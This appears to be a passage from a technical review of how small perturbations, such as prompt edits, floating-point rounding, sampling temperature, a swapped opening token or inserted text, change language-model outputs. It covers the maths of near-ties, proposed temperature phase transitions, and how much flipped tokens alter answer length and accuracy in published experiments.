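| Original margin (Hu and colleagues) | One run of the original prompt | Whether a prompt is fragile |
| Internal shift (Hu and colleagues) | Most of a run on both prompts | Whether a particular rewrite is risky |
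| Entropy jump (Zhou and colleagues) | Probabilities at each generated token | Where a choice is likely in an answer |
| Model's own verdict (Jiang and colleagues) | An extra question for each word | Which words matter, though unreliably |

The easiest thing to predict is whether a switch is likely. Hu and colleagues used the correct answer to calculate the margin, but a user who doesn't know the correct answer could use the top-two margin to predict a change of answer instead of a failure. Predicting where a switch will occur is harder. For words in a prompt, the dependable method is still to delete each one and run the model again, which doesn't predict a switch before it happens.

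If a switch occurs, the runner-up is a good guess for the new top token. It was the usual replacement in Chu and colleagues' rounding experiments, except in one reasoning model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three maths problems in which researchers weakened a model's preference for common words. Each time, the token that moved into first place had ranked second or third. In one solution, "invited" replaced a comma after "There are 4 friends", and the model then included the birthday host in its count. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the new top token had ranked that high.

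It is much harder to predict whether an edit will move the model towards a switch or away from one. In one group of ReClor rewrites that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, 154 narrowed the margin and 160 widened it. The size of the internal shift can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't indicate direction, which matters far more. When Hu and colleagues moved the states of 72 harmful MMLU rewrites halfway back towards those of the original questions, 51% of the answers became correct, compared with only 3% after random changes of the same size.

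A rewrite that causes a failure with the answer options in one order is usually harmless with them in another. Hu and colleagues put the options of new ReClor questions in four different orders and found 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order. Of these, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four.

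## What sampling temperature does to a switching point

The top-ranked token determines greedy output, but most applications sample. Temperature can't reorder the tokens, so a tie between two of them occurs at the same prompt at any temperature. Temperature does change how abruptly the model's choices shift from one token to the other as the prompt changes past that point.

### The slope at a tie

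Let m be the logit of token A minus the logit of token B. Unlike the top-two margin, m turns negative when B takes the lead. If no other token has a noticeable chance, softmax gives A the probability

p = exp(z_A / T) / [exp(z_A / T) + exp(z_B / T)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_A / T) leaves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

At m = 0 the exponential equals 1, so p is one half at every temperature. The slope, the rate at which p changes as m changes, is

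dp/dm = p(1 − p) / T

The same factor made Jones's soft-token loop most sensitive near a tie. At the tie, the slope is (1/2 × 1/2) / T = 1/(4T), so it is ten times as large at T = 0.1 as at T = 1.

Suppose an edit to the prompt moves m from 0.2 to −0.2. The table shows A's probability before and after the edit. It also shows how often two runs begin with different tokens when both use the original prompt, and when one uses the original and the other uses the edited version.

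| Temperature | A before | A after | Runs differ, same prompt | Runs differ, one of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 21% | 79% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

At T = 1, someone who ran each prompt once could hardly tell that the edit had any effect. It would take about 200 runs of each prompt for the difference between probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to reach twice its standard error. Greedy decoding reveals the switch with one run of each prompt, but it gives the same result whether the logit gap is 0.2 or 10.

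Temperature also sets the width of the transition. A's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as m goes from 2.2T to −2.2T, a span of 4.4 logits at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 0.1. As a prompt changes gradually, the probability of sampling A therefore starts to shift long before the tie and keeps shifting after it.

### Repeatable text or a gradual response

At a low temperature, repeated runs of the same prompt tend to agree, but a small change to the prompt can switch the output abruptly. Raising the temperature makes that switch more gradual and the runs less consistent. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that Mistral Large's consistency rate, which measures how often it repeated its output for identical input, fell from 0.973 at T = 0 to 0.828 at T = 1.5 in one task, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another. The second task probably had more inputs for which the leading options were almost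 equally likely, since the model was already less consistent there at T = 0.

Temperature makes little difference where the margin is wide. With a margin of 6, the runner-up has a 0.25% chance at T = 1 and practically none at T = 0.2. This may be why *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that a higher temperature did little to vary most models' stories. Only a version of OLMo trained on example answers changed appreciably. Its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 at T = 0.2 to 76.9 at T = 1. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that the later stages of training make temperature less effective.

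High temperatures also make the model more likely to sample tokens with logits far below the top token's. Suppose 10,000 implausible tokens each have a logit 12 below the top token's. Their combined probability is 6% at T = 1, 77% at T = 1.5 and 96% at T = 2. A single unlucky draw can spoil a solution, as with the cliffs that Ko and colleagues traced to sampling. Many applications therefore exclude the least likely tokens before sampling.

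### Background temperature

Sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but runs can still differ because rounding can flip a near-tie between tokens. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, so their users can't choose greedy decoding.

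Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the variation that remains at T = 0 as a temperature. They find the sampling temperature at which an ideal system with no rounding noise would vary as much as the real system does at T = 0. The background temperature is the average of these values over the conditions in which the real system runs, such as different batch sizes and hardware.

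Noise can be treated as a temperature because sampling is mathematically equivalent to greedy decoding with noisy logits. Adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the largest total gives exactly the softmax probabilities, if the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) whose width is proportional to T. Rounding noise has a different distribution, however, and isn't drawn afresh for each token. The errors usually repeat if the hardware and batch are the same.

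No ideal system exists, so Messina and Scotta used a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, under stable conditions. They had it answer each of 200 questions 32 times at every temperature they tested, with at most 32 tokens per answer. They then put the same questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times each at T = 0. For every question, they recorded the share of answers that were identical to the most common one. They then looked for the temperature at which the distribution of SmolLM3's 200 shares was most similar to that of gpt-4.1-nano's.

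The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, measured the mismatch between SmolLM3 and gpt-4.1-nano. At T = 0, SmolLM3 always repeated itself and the distance was 0.87, which implies that gpt-4.1-nano gave more than one answer to 87% of the questions. The distance was smallest, at 0.12, when SmolLM3 ran at T = 0.05. The table adds a second reference model and three more commercial systems, which answered only 30 of the questions.

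| Model at T = 0 | Estimate from SmolLM3-3B | Estimate from Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates from the two reference models differ by a factor of about two, as expected, because a model with many near-ties produces a given amount of variation at a lower temperature. Each estimate depends on both the reference model's margins and the noise in the system under test. The unequal number of runs probably also inflates the figures, since an alternative answer with a 1% chance turns up at least once in 63% of sets of 100 runs, but in only 28% of sets of 32. The figure for claude-sonnet-4 is zero because its short answers to 30 questions never varied, but longer answers might have.

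Even so, the size is plausible. At a temperature of 0.075, the equivalent noise in the gap between two tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.14, roughly twice the smallest change in the margin that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in bfloat16.

### How temperature moves the switch in a whole text

Changing the sampling temperature doesn't move the point where two tokens are equally likely, but it can move the point where the outcome of the finished text switches, because each sampled token alters the margins between candidate tokens at later steps.

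Suppose a model begins with A or B, where m is again A's lead, and that one later choice settles whether the answer is right or wrong. After A, the right ending leads by 2 logits. After B, the wrong ending leads by 0.5. With greedy decoding the answer is right whenever m is positive, so the outcome switches exactly at the tie. At T = 1, texts that begin with A end correctly 88% of the time, and texts that begin with B do so 38% of the time. The share of right answers is

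0.88p + 0.38(1 − p)

At T = 1, the probability of a right answer is one half when p = 0.24, which corresponds to m = −1.13. For any prompt with m between −1.13 and 0, greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, while most samples at T = 1 give the right one. At T = 0.1 the outcome switches at m = −0.001, very close to the tie at m = 0. If the two later leads were swapped, the switch at T = 1 would come at m = +1.13 instead. Whether a higher temperature moves the switch up or down in m therefore depends on how likely the model is to stay on each course after starting it.

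### What would count as a phase transition

Several physicists have asked whether temperature has switching points of its own, values at which the character of the text changes suddenly. Strictly, a phase transition is a temperature at which some quantity jumps, diverges or has a kink in an infinitely large system, which here means an infinitely long text. In a text of fixed length, every probability changes smoothly with T above zero, so a steep curve isn't enough to show a phase transition. The curve has to keep getting steeper, or the quantity has to keep growing, as the texts get longer. A rapid change that stays smooth however long the texts get is a crossover. Arnold and colleagues use a looser definition of a phase transition that covers any sudden shift in behaviour.

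A language model applies temperature to one token at a time, whereas temperature in a physical system acts on whole states. Suppose A has a probability of 0.55 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while B has a probability of 0.45 and leads to only one. Each text with A then has a probability of 0.055, and the text with B has 0.45. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole texts squares these probabilities and rescales them, so B comes up 87% of the time. Applying it token by token instead raises A's share to 60%. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) note in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that the two procedures generally give different distributions. In this example, lowering the temperature token by token makes the model write the less probable texts more often. Arnold and colleagues observed the same effect, which can't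 occur in a physical system in equilibrium.

### The proposed critical temperatures

The lowest proposed temperatures are for the point where output stops being practically fixed. *Study of the possibility of phase transitions in LLMs* (Bahamondes, 2023) puts this point near 0.1 in GPT-2. Arnold and colleagues found that the measure they had applied to numbers in prompts peaks at about 0.02 in Pythia-70M. But they tested only ten-token continuations of one sentence, and they stress that the results depend strongly on the prompt.

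A single near-tie between two tokens could produce a peak like that. A choice between two tokens responds most strongly to temperature when T is between about a quarter and two-fifths of the margin, depending on how the response is measured. A peak at 0.02 would therefore fit a margin of 0.05 to 0.08 somewhere in the continuation. Lowering the temperature near this peak also made the texts less probable, which would happen if the runner-up token led to more probable texts than the top token did.

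Other proposals concern repetition. In *Critical Phase Transition in a Large Language Model*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position was correlated with a proper noun at another. They added up these correlations over all pairs of positions and divided the sum by the length of the text. The result levels off as texts get longer if correlations fade quickly with distance. It levelled off at temperatures above about 1, but at lower temperatures it kept growing up to the longest texts they examined, and the texts were repetitive. They found this first in GPT-2 and later in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and small models trained on five other languages behaved similarly.

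This comes closest to the strict test, although their texts had at most 1,024 tags, which is far from infinite. Nakaishi and colleagues also suggest, on weaker grounds, that human language itself sits at the critical point, partly because Pythia predicts human text best at T = 1. But training adjusts a model to predict human text at T = 1, so the fit should be best there whether or not there is a transition.

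Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, had two newer models write long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick*. At T = 0.1, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept cycling through the devouring of a man, a whale and a ship. Mikhaylovskiy looked for regular cycles in the similarity between words up to 100 places apart, and estimated that they disappear at about T = 0.8. The tested temperatures were 0.3 apart, so the change could be anywhere between 0.7 and 1. Mikhaylovskiy considers 0.8 more correct than Bahamondes's 0.1, but Nakaishi and colleagues think Bahamondes probably found a different phenomenon. Nakaishi and colleagues' interpretation seems more likely, because a text can vary between runs and still end in a loop.

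The highest values mostly mark the point where text stops making sense. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) define an energy from the dot products between the input vectors of all the tokens in a text. This energy changed sharply at a temperature of about 1.2 in Qwen2.5 models of every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 texts at each temperature and measured how much the texts' vectors varied from one text to another. This variation peaked near 1.4 in the Qwen3 family.

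Arnold and colleagues saw text become disordered at a temperature of about 0.5, but they prefer to call this change a crossover. They found a similar one in a simple model that draws each word according to its overall frequency and ignores the other words. The 10,000 implausible tokens above behave the same way, together reaching half of the probability at T = 12 / ln(10,000), or about 1.3. Their share rises rapidly but smoothly around that point even in a single draw, so the rise doesn't require interaction between words.

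| Study | Models | Measure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Change in the distribution of ten-token texts | 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Bahamondes | GPT-2 | Correlations between tokens, statistics of their vectors | 0.1 |
| Mikhaylovskiy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-Mini | Cycles in word similarity | 0.8 |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | Correlations between parts of speech | 1 |
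| Sun and Haghighat | Qwen2.5 | Energy from token vectors | 1.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3 | Fluctuations of token vectors | 1.4 |

The values differ mainly because the studies measure different changes, and partly because the models, prompts and text lengths differ. Repetition can end at one temperature and nonsense can start at another.

A sharp peak can also be misleading evidence of a transition. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of interacting models in which a peak grew with group size at the rate known from a standard model of magnets, but the cause was that the models' built-in bias faded quickly as the temperature rose. Ruan and colleagues caution that text generation isn't a system in equilibrium, and report that their curves converge as texts lengthen from 100 to 300 tokens. If the height of the peak also converges, that is evidence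 against a transition in the strict sense.

### A language with no critical temperature

Part of the evidence for a transition near temperature 1 is that correlations follow power laws, meaning they fall by the same factor each time the distance doubles. Physical systems typically show power laws at a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow tested whether power laws imply a critical point, using an artificial language whose next-token probabilities they could calculate exactly without training a network.

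Kühn and Rosenow used a language with 16 symbols. A starting symbol produces two others, each of those produces two more, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 tokens. They sampled texts at various temperatures and measured the mutual information between the last token and earlier ones, which is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. It followed a power law at every temperature they tested. Raising the temperature made the mutual information smaller and its decline steeper, but the change was gradual, with no critical temperature.

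They explain this by the shape of the tree. Two tokens are related through their nearest common ancestor, and doubling the distance between them typically adds one step up the tree and one step down. Suppose each step multiplies the correlation by 0.8. Each doubling then multiplies it by 0.8² = 0.64, so the correlation falls as a power law of distance. If a change in temperature lowered 0.8 to 0.7, each doubling would multiply the correlation by 0.49, and the decay would still be a power law.

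Power laws on their own are therefore poor evidence that a model is at a critical point. This objection doesn't apply to the other finding of Nakaishi and colleagues, that correlations accumulate without levelling off at low temperatures. The artificial language may also lack the process behind that finding. In the loops that Farid studied, a passage becomes more likely because it has already occurred, and the language's rules have no such effect. At the highest temperatures, most of the mutual information was too small to measure, leaving as few as three points for the fit. Kühn and Rosenow don't rule out transitions in trained models. They point to *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026), where the rules for a symbol depend on its neighbours and a transition does appear. That transition occurs when a temperature-like setting of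 the grammar changes, not the sampling temperature.

Many current models rarely repeat themselves even at temperatures well below 1, which seems to contradict a transition at T = 1. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that text stays natural only up to a certain length, which shrinks as the temperature moves away from the critical point. In models with large context windows, that length may be longer than ordinary tasks require.

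## Whether long generations amplify or absorb a switched token

In a longer text, rounding errors or an edit have more chances to switch a token, but the model also has more chances to recover. Researchers have found evidence of both, depending on whether they compare the texts' wording, length or final answers.

### How many texts contain a flip

If each token flips with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a text of n tokens contains at least one flip is

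1 − (1 − r)^n

Batching flipped 0.19% of tokens in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's float16 experiment. At that rate, about 43% of 300-token texts (1 − 0.9981^300) and 85% of 1,000-token texts would contain at least one flip. Chu and colleagues measured rates of 0.3% to 1.3% in bfloat16, which imply at least one flip in 59% to 98% of 300-token texts.

The formula works well for some short texts. After ordinary training on school maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's model wrote answers averaging 119 tokens, and batching flipped about 0.65% of the tokens. The formula predicted that 54% of the answers would differ, and 53.8% did.

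The assumption that flips are independent fails badly for some longer texts. Du and colleagues compared bfloat16 and float16 on school maths problems, with solutions of about 170 tokens, and on 50 harder problems from the MATH-500 set, where solutions averaged 606 tokens for TinyLlama and 438 for Llama-3.2-3B. On the school problems, the two formats produced identical texts 41% of the time for TinyLlama and 31% for Llama-3.2-3B. If flips were independent, those shares should have fallen to about 4% and 5% on the harder problems, but they were 44% and 30%.

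One likely reason is that near-ties cluster in certain texts. Suppose half of all texts never flip and the other half flip at 0.38% per token. The average rate is still 0.19%, but only 34% of 300-token texts contain a flip, and the share can't exceed 50% at any length. Some of TinyLlama's longer solutions may also have fallen into repetitive loops, where margins tend to widen.

The flip rate depends on how the processor divides up the work. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed more than half of the margins in a small Qwen model with sequences of 256 tokens, but none with sequences of 512 tokens at the batch sizes they tried. A flip rate measured at one sequence length may therefore be wrong for another.

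Chu and colleagues corrected each switched token as it occurred, along with the vectors stored for that token. An average of 0.93 to 2.35 corrections per text kept the whole output identical to the reference, so one or two switched tokens can cause hundreds of differences.

### Large changes in length and accuracy

Of the 59 TinyLlama pairs that differed between the two 16-bit formats, 24 also differed in length. Du and colleagues report a mean difference of 34 tokens and a maximum of 236. They stopped every text at 256 tokens, so many of the equal-length pairs probably reached the limit, and the differences without that limit may be larger.

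Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an early version of their paper on GPUs and rounding. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The two reasoning models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the other two had a limit of 2,048.

The table shows the standard deviation of the results across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16. The length figures are averages of the standard deviations for individual questions. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems.

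| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (points) | Accuracy on MATH-500 (points) | Length on AIME 2024 (tokens) | Length on MATH-500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

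On MATH-500, the first model's wording differed between set-ups for more than 90% of problems in bfloat16 but only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding caused nearly all of the variation.

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is surprisingly large, even for a test of 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 30, or 9.1 points, and a model that reliably solves some problems and fails others should vary less than that. Either the 12 results happened to be unusually spread out, or some set-ups made many answers worse at once. The small number of problems explains much of the contrast with MATH-500, because equally unstable answers would produce a standard deviation about four times as large on 30 problems as on 500.

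The token limits partly explain the contrast in length, since the outputs of a model that must stop at 2,048 tokens can't vary by 9,000. As a share of the limit, the spread on AIME was about 28% for the reasoning models and 6% to 10% for the others. A single run that loops until it reaches the limit could account for a difference of more than 20,000 tokens.

When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs on each of six set-ups, the first model's standard deviation on AIME fell to 0.37 points. The same figure was 0.74 in 32-bit arithmetic, so most of the remaining variation was probably sampling noise. Changing the hardware therefore seems to act like a new random draw, which can alter any single answer without making the model better or worse on average.

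This model may also exaggerate the problem, since it was the exception in the earlier rounding experiments.

### A first token that matters 200 tokens later

Rounding experiments can't show whether a switched token has a lasting influence of its own, because the text after it changes too. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the token's effect from that of the later text in three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). These models usually begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To", and texts that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be much longer.

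The researchers took the first 200 tokens of a solution, replaced only the first one, and let the model continue. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when "First" replaced "Okay" or "Alright".

| Task | Remaining tokens, original | Remaining tokens, "First" | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, "First" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1,019 | 347 | 94.8% | 94.5% |
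| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 2,796 | 1,859 | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 2,587 | 2,250 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 677 | 485 | 50.4% | 48.6% |

Replacing a single token cut the remaining reasoning on school maths problems by two-thirds but barely changed accuracy. In the Llama-based model, however, the same replacement lowered accuracy on those problems by 3.1 points.

The reverse replacement could change the answers substantially. When "Okay" replaced "First" or "To" on MATH-500, the Qwen model's remaining text grew from 240 to 1,104 tokens and its accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.9%. Across the three models, accuracy rose by 8 to 13 points. The extra reasoning probably helped most on problems where the short solution had gone wrong.

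The switched token's influence faded slowly. In the smallest model, switching to "First" reduced the remaining length by 79% when the researchers kept the next 49 tokens, and by 64% when they kept the next 199.

To find out how one token could affect text much later in a response, Liu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities after "First" and "Okay" with the rest of the text held fixed. In the two sets of maths problems, the most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Blocking attention to the first token at sensitive positions narrowed the gap in length by 51% to 96%. The first token therefore seems to directly affect a few later choices, such as whether to check a result. On HumanEval, however, blocking attention to it at every third position worked better than blocking it at the sensitive ones in two of the three models, so this explanation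 is less secure for programming.

An opening word is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to associate certain expressions with long or short reasoning, but "large" and "big" in the middle of a paragraph are unlikely to have such associations. The three models also share a teacher, so the effect may be weaker in models with different training.

### Different texts with the same outcome

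One problem in that study asks how many goldfish a shop owner has sold, at a profit of $0.50 each, if he is 45% short of the $100 he needs for a tank. The original solution used another 659 tokens after the first 200. After the switch to "First", the model used only 224. Both solutions found that he had $55 and had sold 110 fish, and much of the extra text in the original repeated a calculation that was already correct.

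Programs offer a stricter test because a computer can run them. Du and colleagues used the 164 problems in HumanEval, each of which describes a function and tests the model's code. TinyLlama's programs had the same result in both number formats in every case, although only 32% matched token for token. For Qwen2.5-3B, 97.6% had the same result and 26.2% matched token for token.

TinyLlama's 100% agreement is almost meaningless because the model solved only 0.6% of the programming problems. Two unrelated sets of programs with that success rate would agree 98.8% of the time, since nearly all of them would fail, and two failed programs count as agreeing even if they contain different mistakes. In maths, wrong answers lower agreement because two wrong numbers usually differ. This may be why TinyLlama gave the same answer to only 58% of the school maths problems.

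The comparison is fairer if it excludes problems that a model failed in both formats. The counts below follow from the scores Du and colleagues report.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, programs | Qwen2.5-3B, school maths | Llama-3.2-3B, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in both formats | 82 | 18 | 65 |
| Solved in only one format | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| Solved in neither format | 78 | 63 | 33 |
| Solved in both, as a share of those solved at all | 95% | 49% | 97% |

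Agreement on failures does not explain Qwen's result on programs, since the share is still 95% when those cases are excluded. Its solutions to the maths problems were far more fragile. But Llama-3.2-3B was about as stable on maths as Qwen was on programs, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. Llama also had a more suitable prompt and solved far more of the maths problems. A model that solves a problem reliably can probably do so in several ways, while one that succeeds only occasionally depends on getting particular steps right.

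The timing of a flip may also help explain why programs are stable. In a subset of 100 HumanEval problems, Qwen's texts typically first differed around token 83. By then a short function may be nearly complete, and a different comment or explanation after it would not affect the test results.

### How recovery can hide a switch

A model can correct itself even after a switched token sends its solution in the wrong direction. About a third of the solutions in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff token still reached the correct answer.

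Suppose a solution is either on course or off course. At each step, one that is on course goes off with probability a, and one that is off course recovers with probability b. If a switch knocks one of two solutions off course, the difference between their chances of being on course after n steps is

(1 − a − b)^n

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.04, the difference shrinks from 100 percentage points to 8 after 50 steps. Without recovery (b = 0), it is still 61 points. So a long text absorbs the average effect of a switch if the model regularly recovers from its errors, but not if an error is irreversible, as when an agent has already sent a message.

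A switched token can change an individual answer even if it has no lasting effect on the model's success rate. In this example, both solutions eventually have a b / (a + b) = 0.8 chance of being on course. If their later steps are independent, their outcomes still differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This could explain why Yuan and colleagues found unstable individual answers but much more stable averages.

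### How much inserted text has a lasting effect

An edit during a long task can be much larger than one token, for example when a tool adds a paragraph to the conversation. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much text it takes to move a model permanently to a different subject or style. He made gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, respond to its own output for 30 steps. Partway through, he inserted text written to fit the context. He clustered the texts by similarity and checked whether each run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

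When the loop appended each output to the previous text, about 40 inserted tokens were enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster. Because the model was sampling, two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so the 40 tokens added only about 15 percentage points. With 400 tokens, 67% of runs differed, 32 points more than the baseline. An experimenter who didn't subtract this baseline would credit the inserted text with differences caused by random sampling.

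Kaplanski counted the runs that left their original cluster when he inserted the text and were still outside it at the end, because a different ending alone doesn't show that the insertion had a lasting effect. He also used a stricter measure, counting only the runs that ended in the cluster they had entered at the insertion.

| Memory | Still outside the original cluster | Still in the new cluster |
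|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 36% with 400 tokens | About 16% with up to 400 tokens |
| Full history | 50% with about 400 tokens, 75–80% with 1,500 | 51% with 1,500 tokens |

With limited memory, the inserted text usually dropped out of the context before the end, much as the disturbed prompt did in *Chaos in reason* when attention had a medium-sized window. With the full history, the model could keep attending to the insertion. The 51% has a 95% interval from 41% to 61%, so the amount of inserted text needed for a lasting move in half of the runs could be about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

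Inserting more text did not always raise the share still in the new cluster, which fell to 32% with 2,000 tokens and was 41% with 3,000. Much of this dip disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, so it probably doesn't mean that larger insertions are easier to absorb.

In a replace loop, each output becomes the whole of the next input, so inserting a text in place of an output erases everything before it. Almost every run then switches, mainly because the procedure has overwritten the state. When Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step without storing it as the next state, only 12% to 32% of runs switched. This change lowered the switching rate by 60 to 80 percentage points in replace loops and by 14 to 34 points in append loops.

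These loops provide little evidence about the effect of switching a single token, since the smallest insertion was five tokens long. They also have no correct answer, and whether two texts belong to the same cluster doesn't show whether they agree on the facts.

### Tasks, lengths and the missing comparison

The case for amplification is strongest for exact wording, the length of open-ended reasoning, and final answers to problems that the model solves only some of the time. If the original and switched continuations are independent attempts, each with success rate p, the chance that one succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p = 0.5 and about 2% when p = 0.99. A switch is therefore more likely to change the outcome on difficult competition problems, and more likely to be absorbed on school maths and short programs once a model is good at them.

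The effect of length is harder to isolate because none of these experiments varied the length of a task while keeping its difficulty constant. AIME solutions are longer than MATH-500 solutions, but the problems are also harder, and the number of problems affects how much the score varies. Texts of a few hundred tokens can already differ in nearly every word after a flip. Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens gives the model more chances to make mistakes and to check for them.

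None of these studies tested a current frontier model. The rounding and first-token experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that models with more than 70 billion might behave differently. Stronger models may recover from more errors, but people also give them longer and harder tasks.

A direct comparison would switch one plausible token at matched positions in a frontier model's output, then sample many continuations with and without the switch. It would use short and long tasks of similar difficulty and record both the wording and the outcome. The continuations without the switch would also show how much results vary from random sampling alone. For a change in success rate from 50% to 55% to be twice its standard error, each position tested would need about 800 continuations with the switch and 800 without it.
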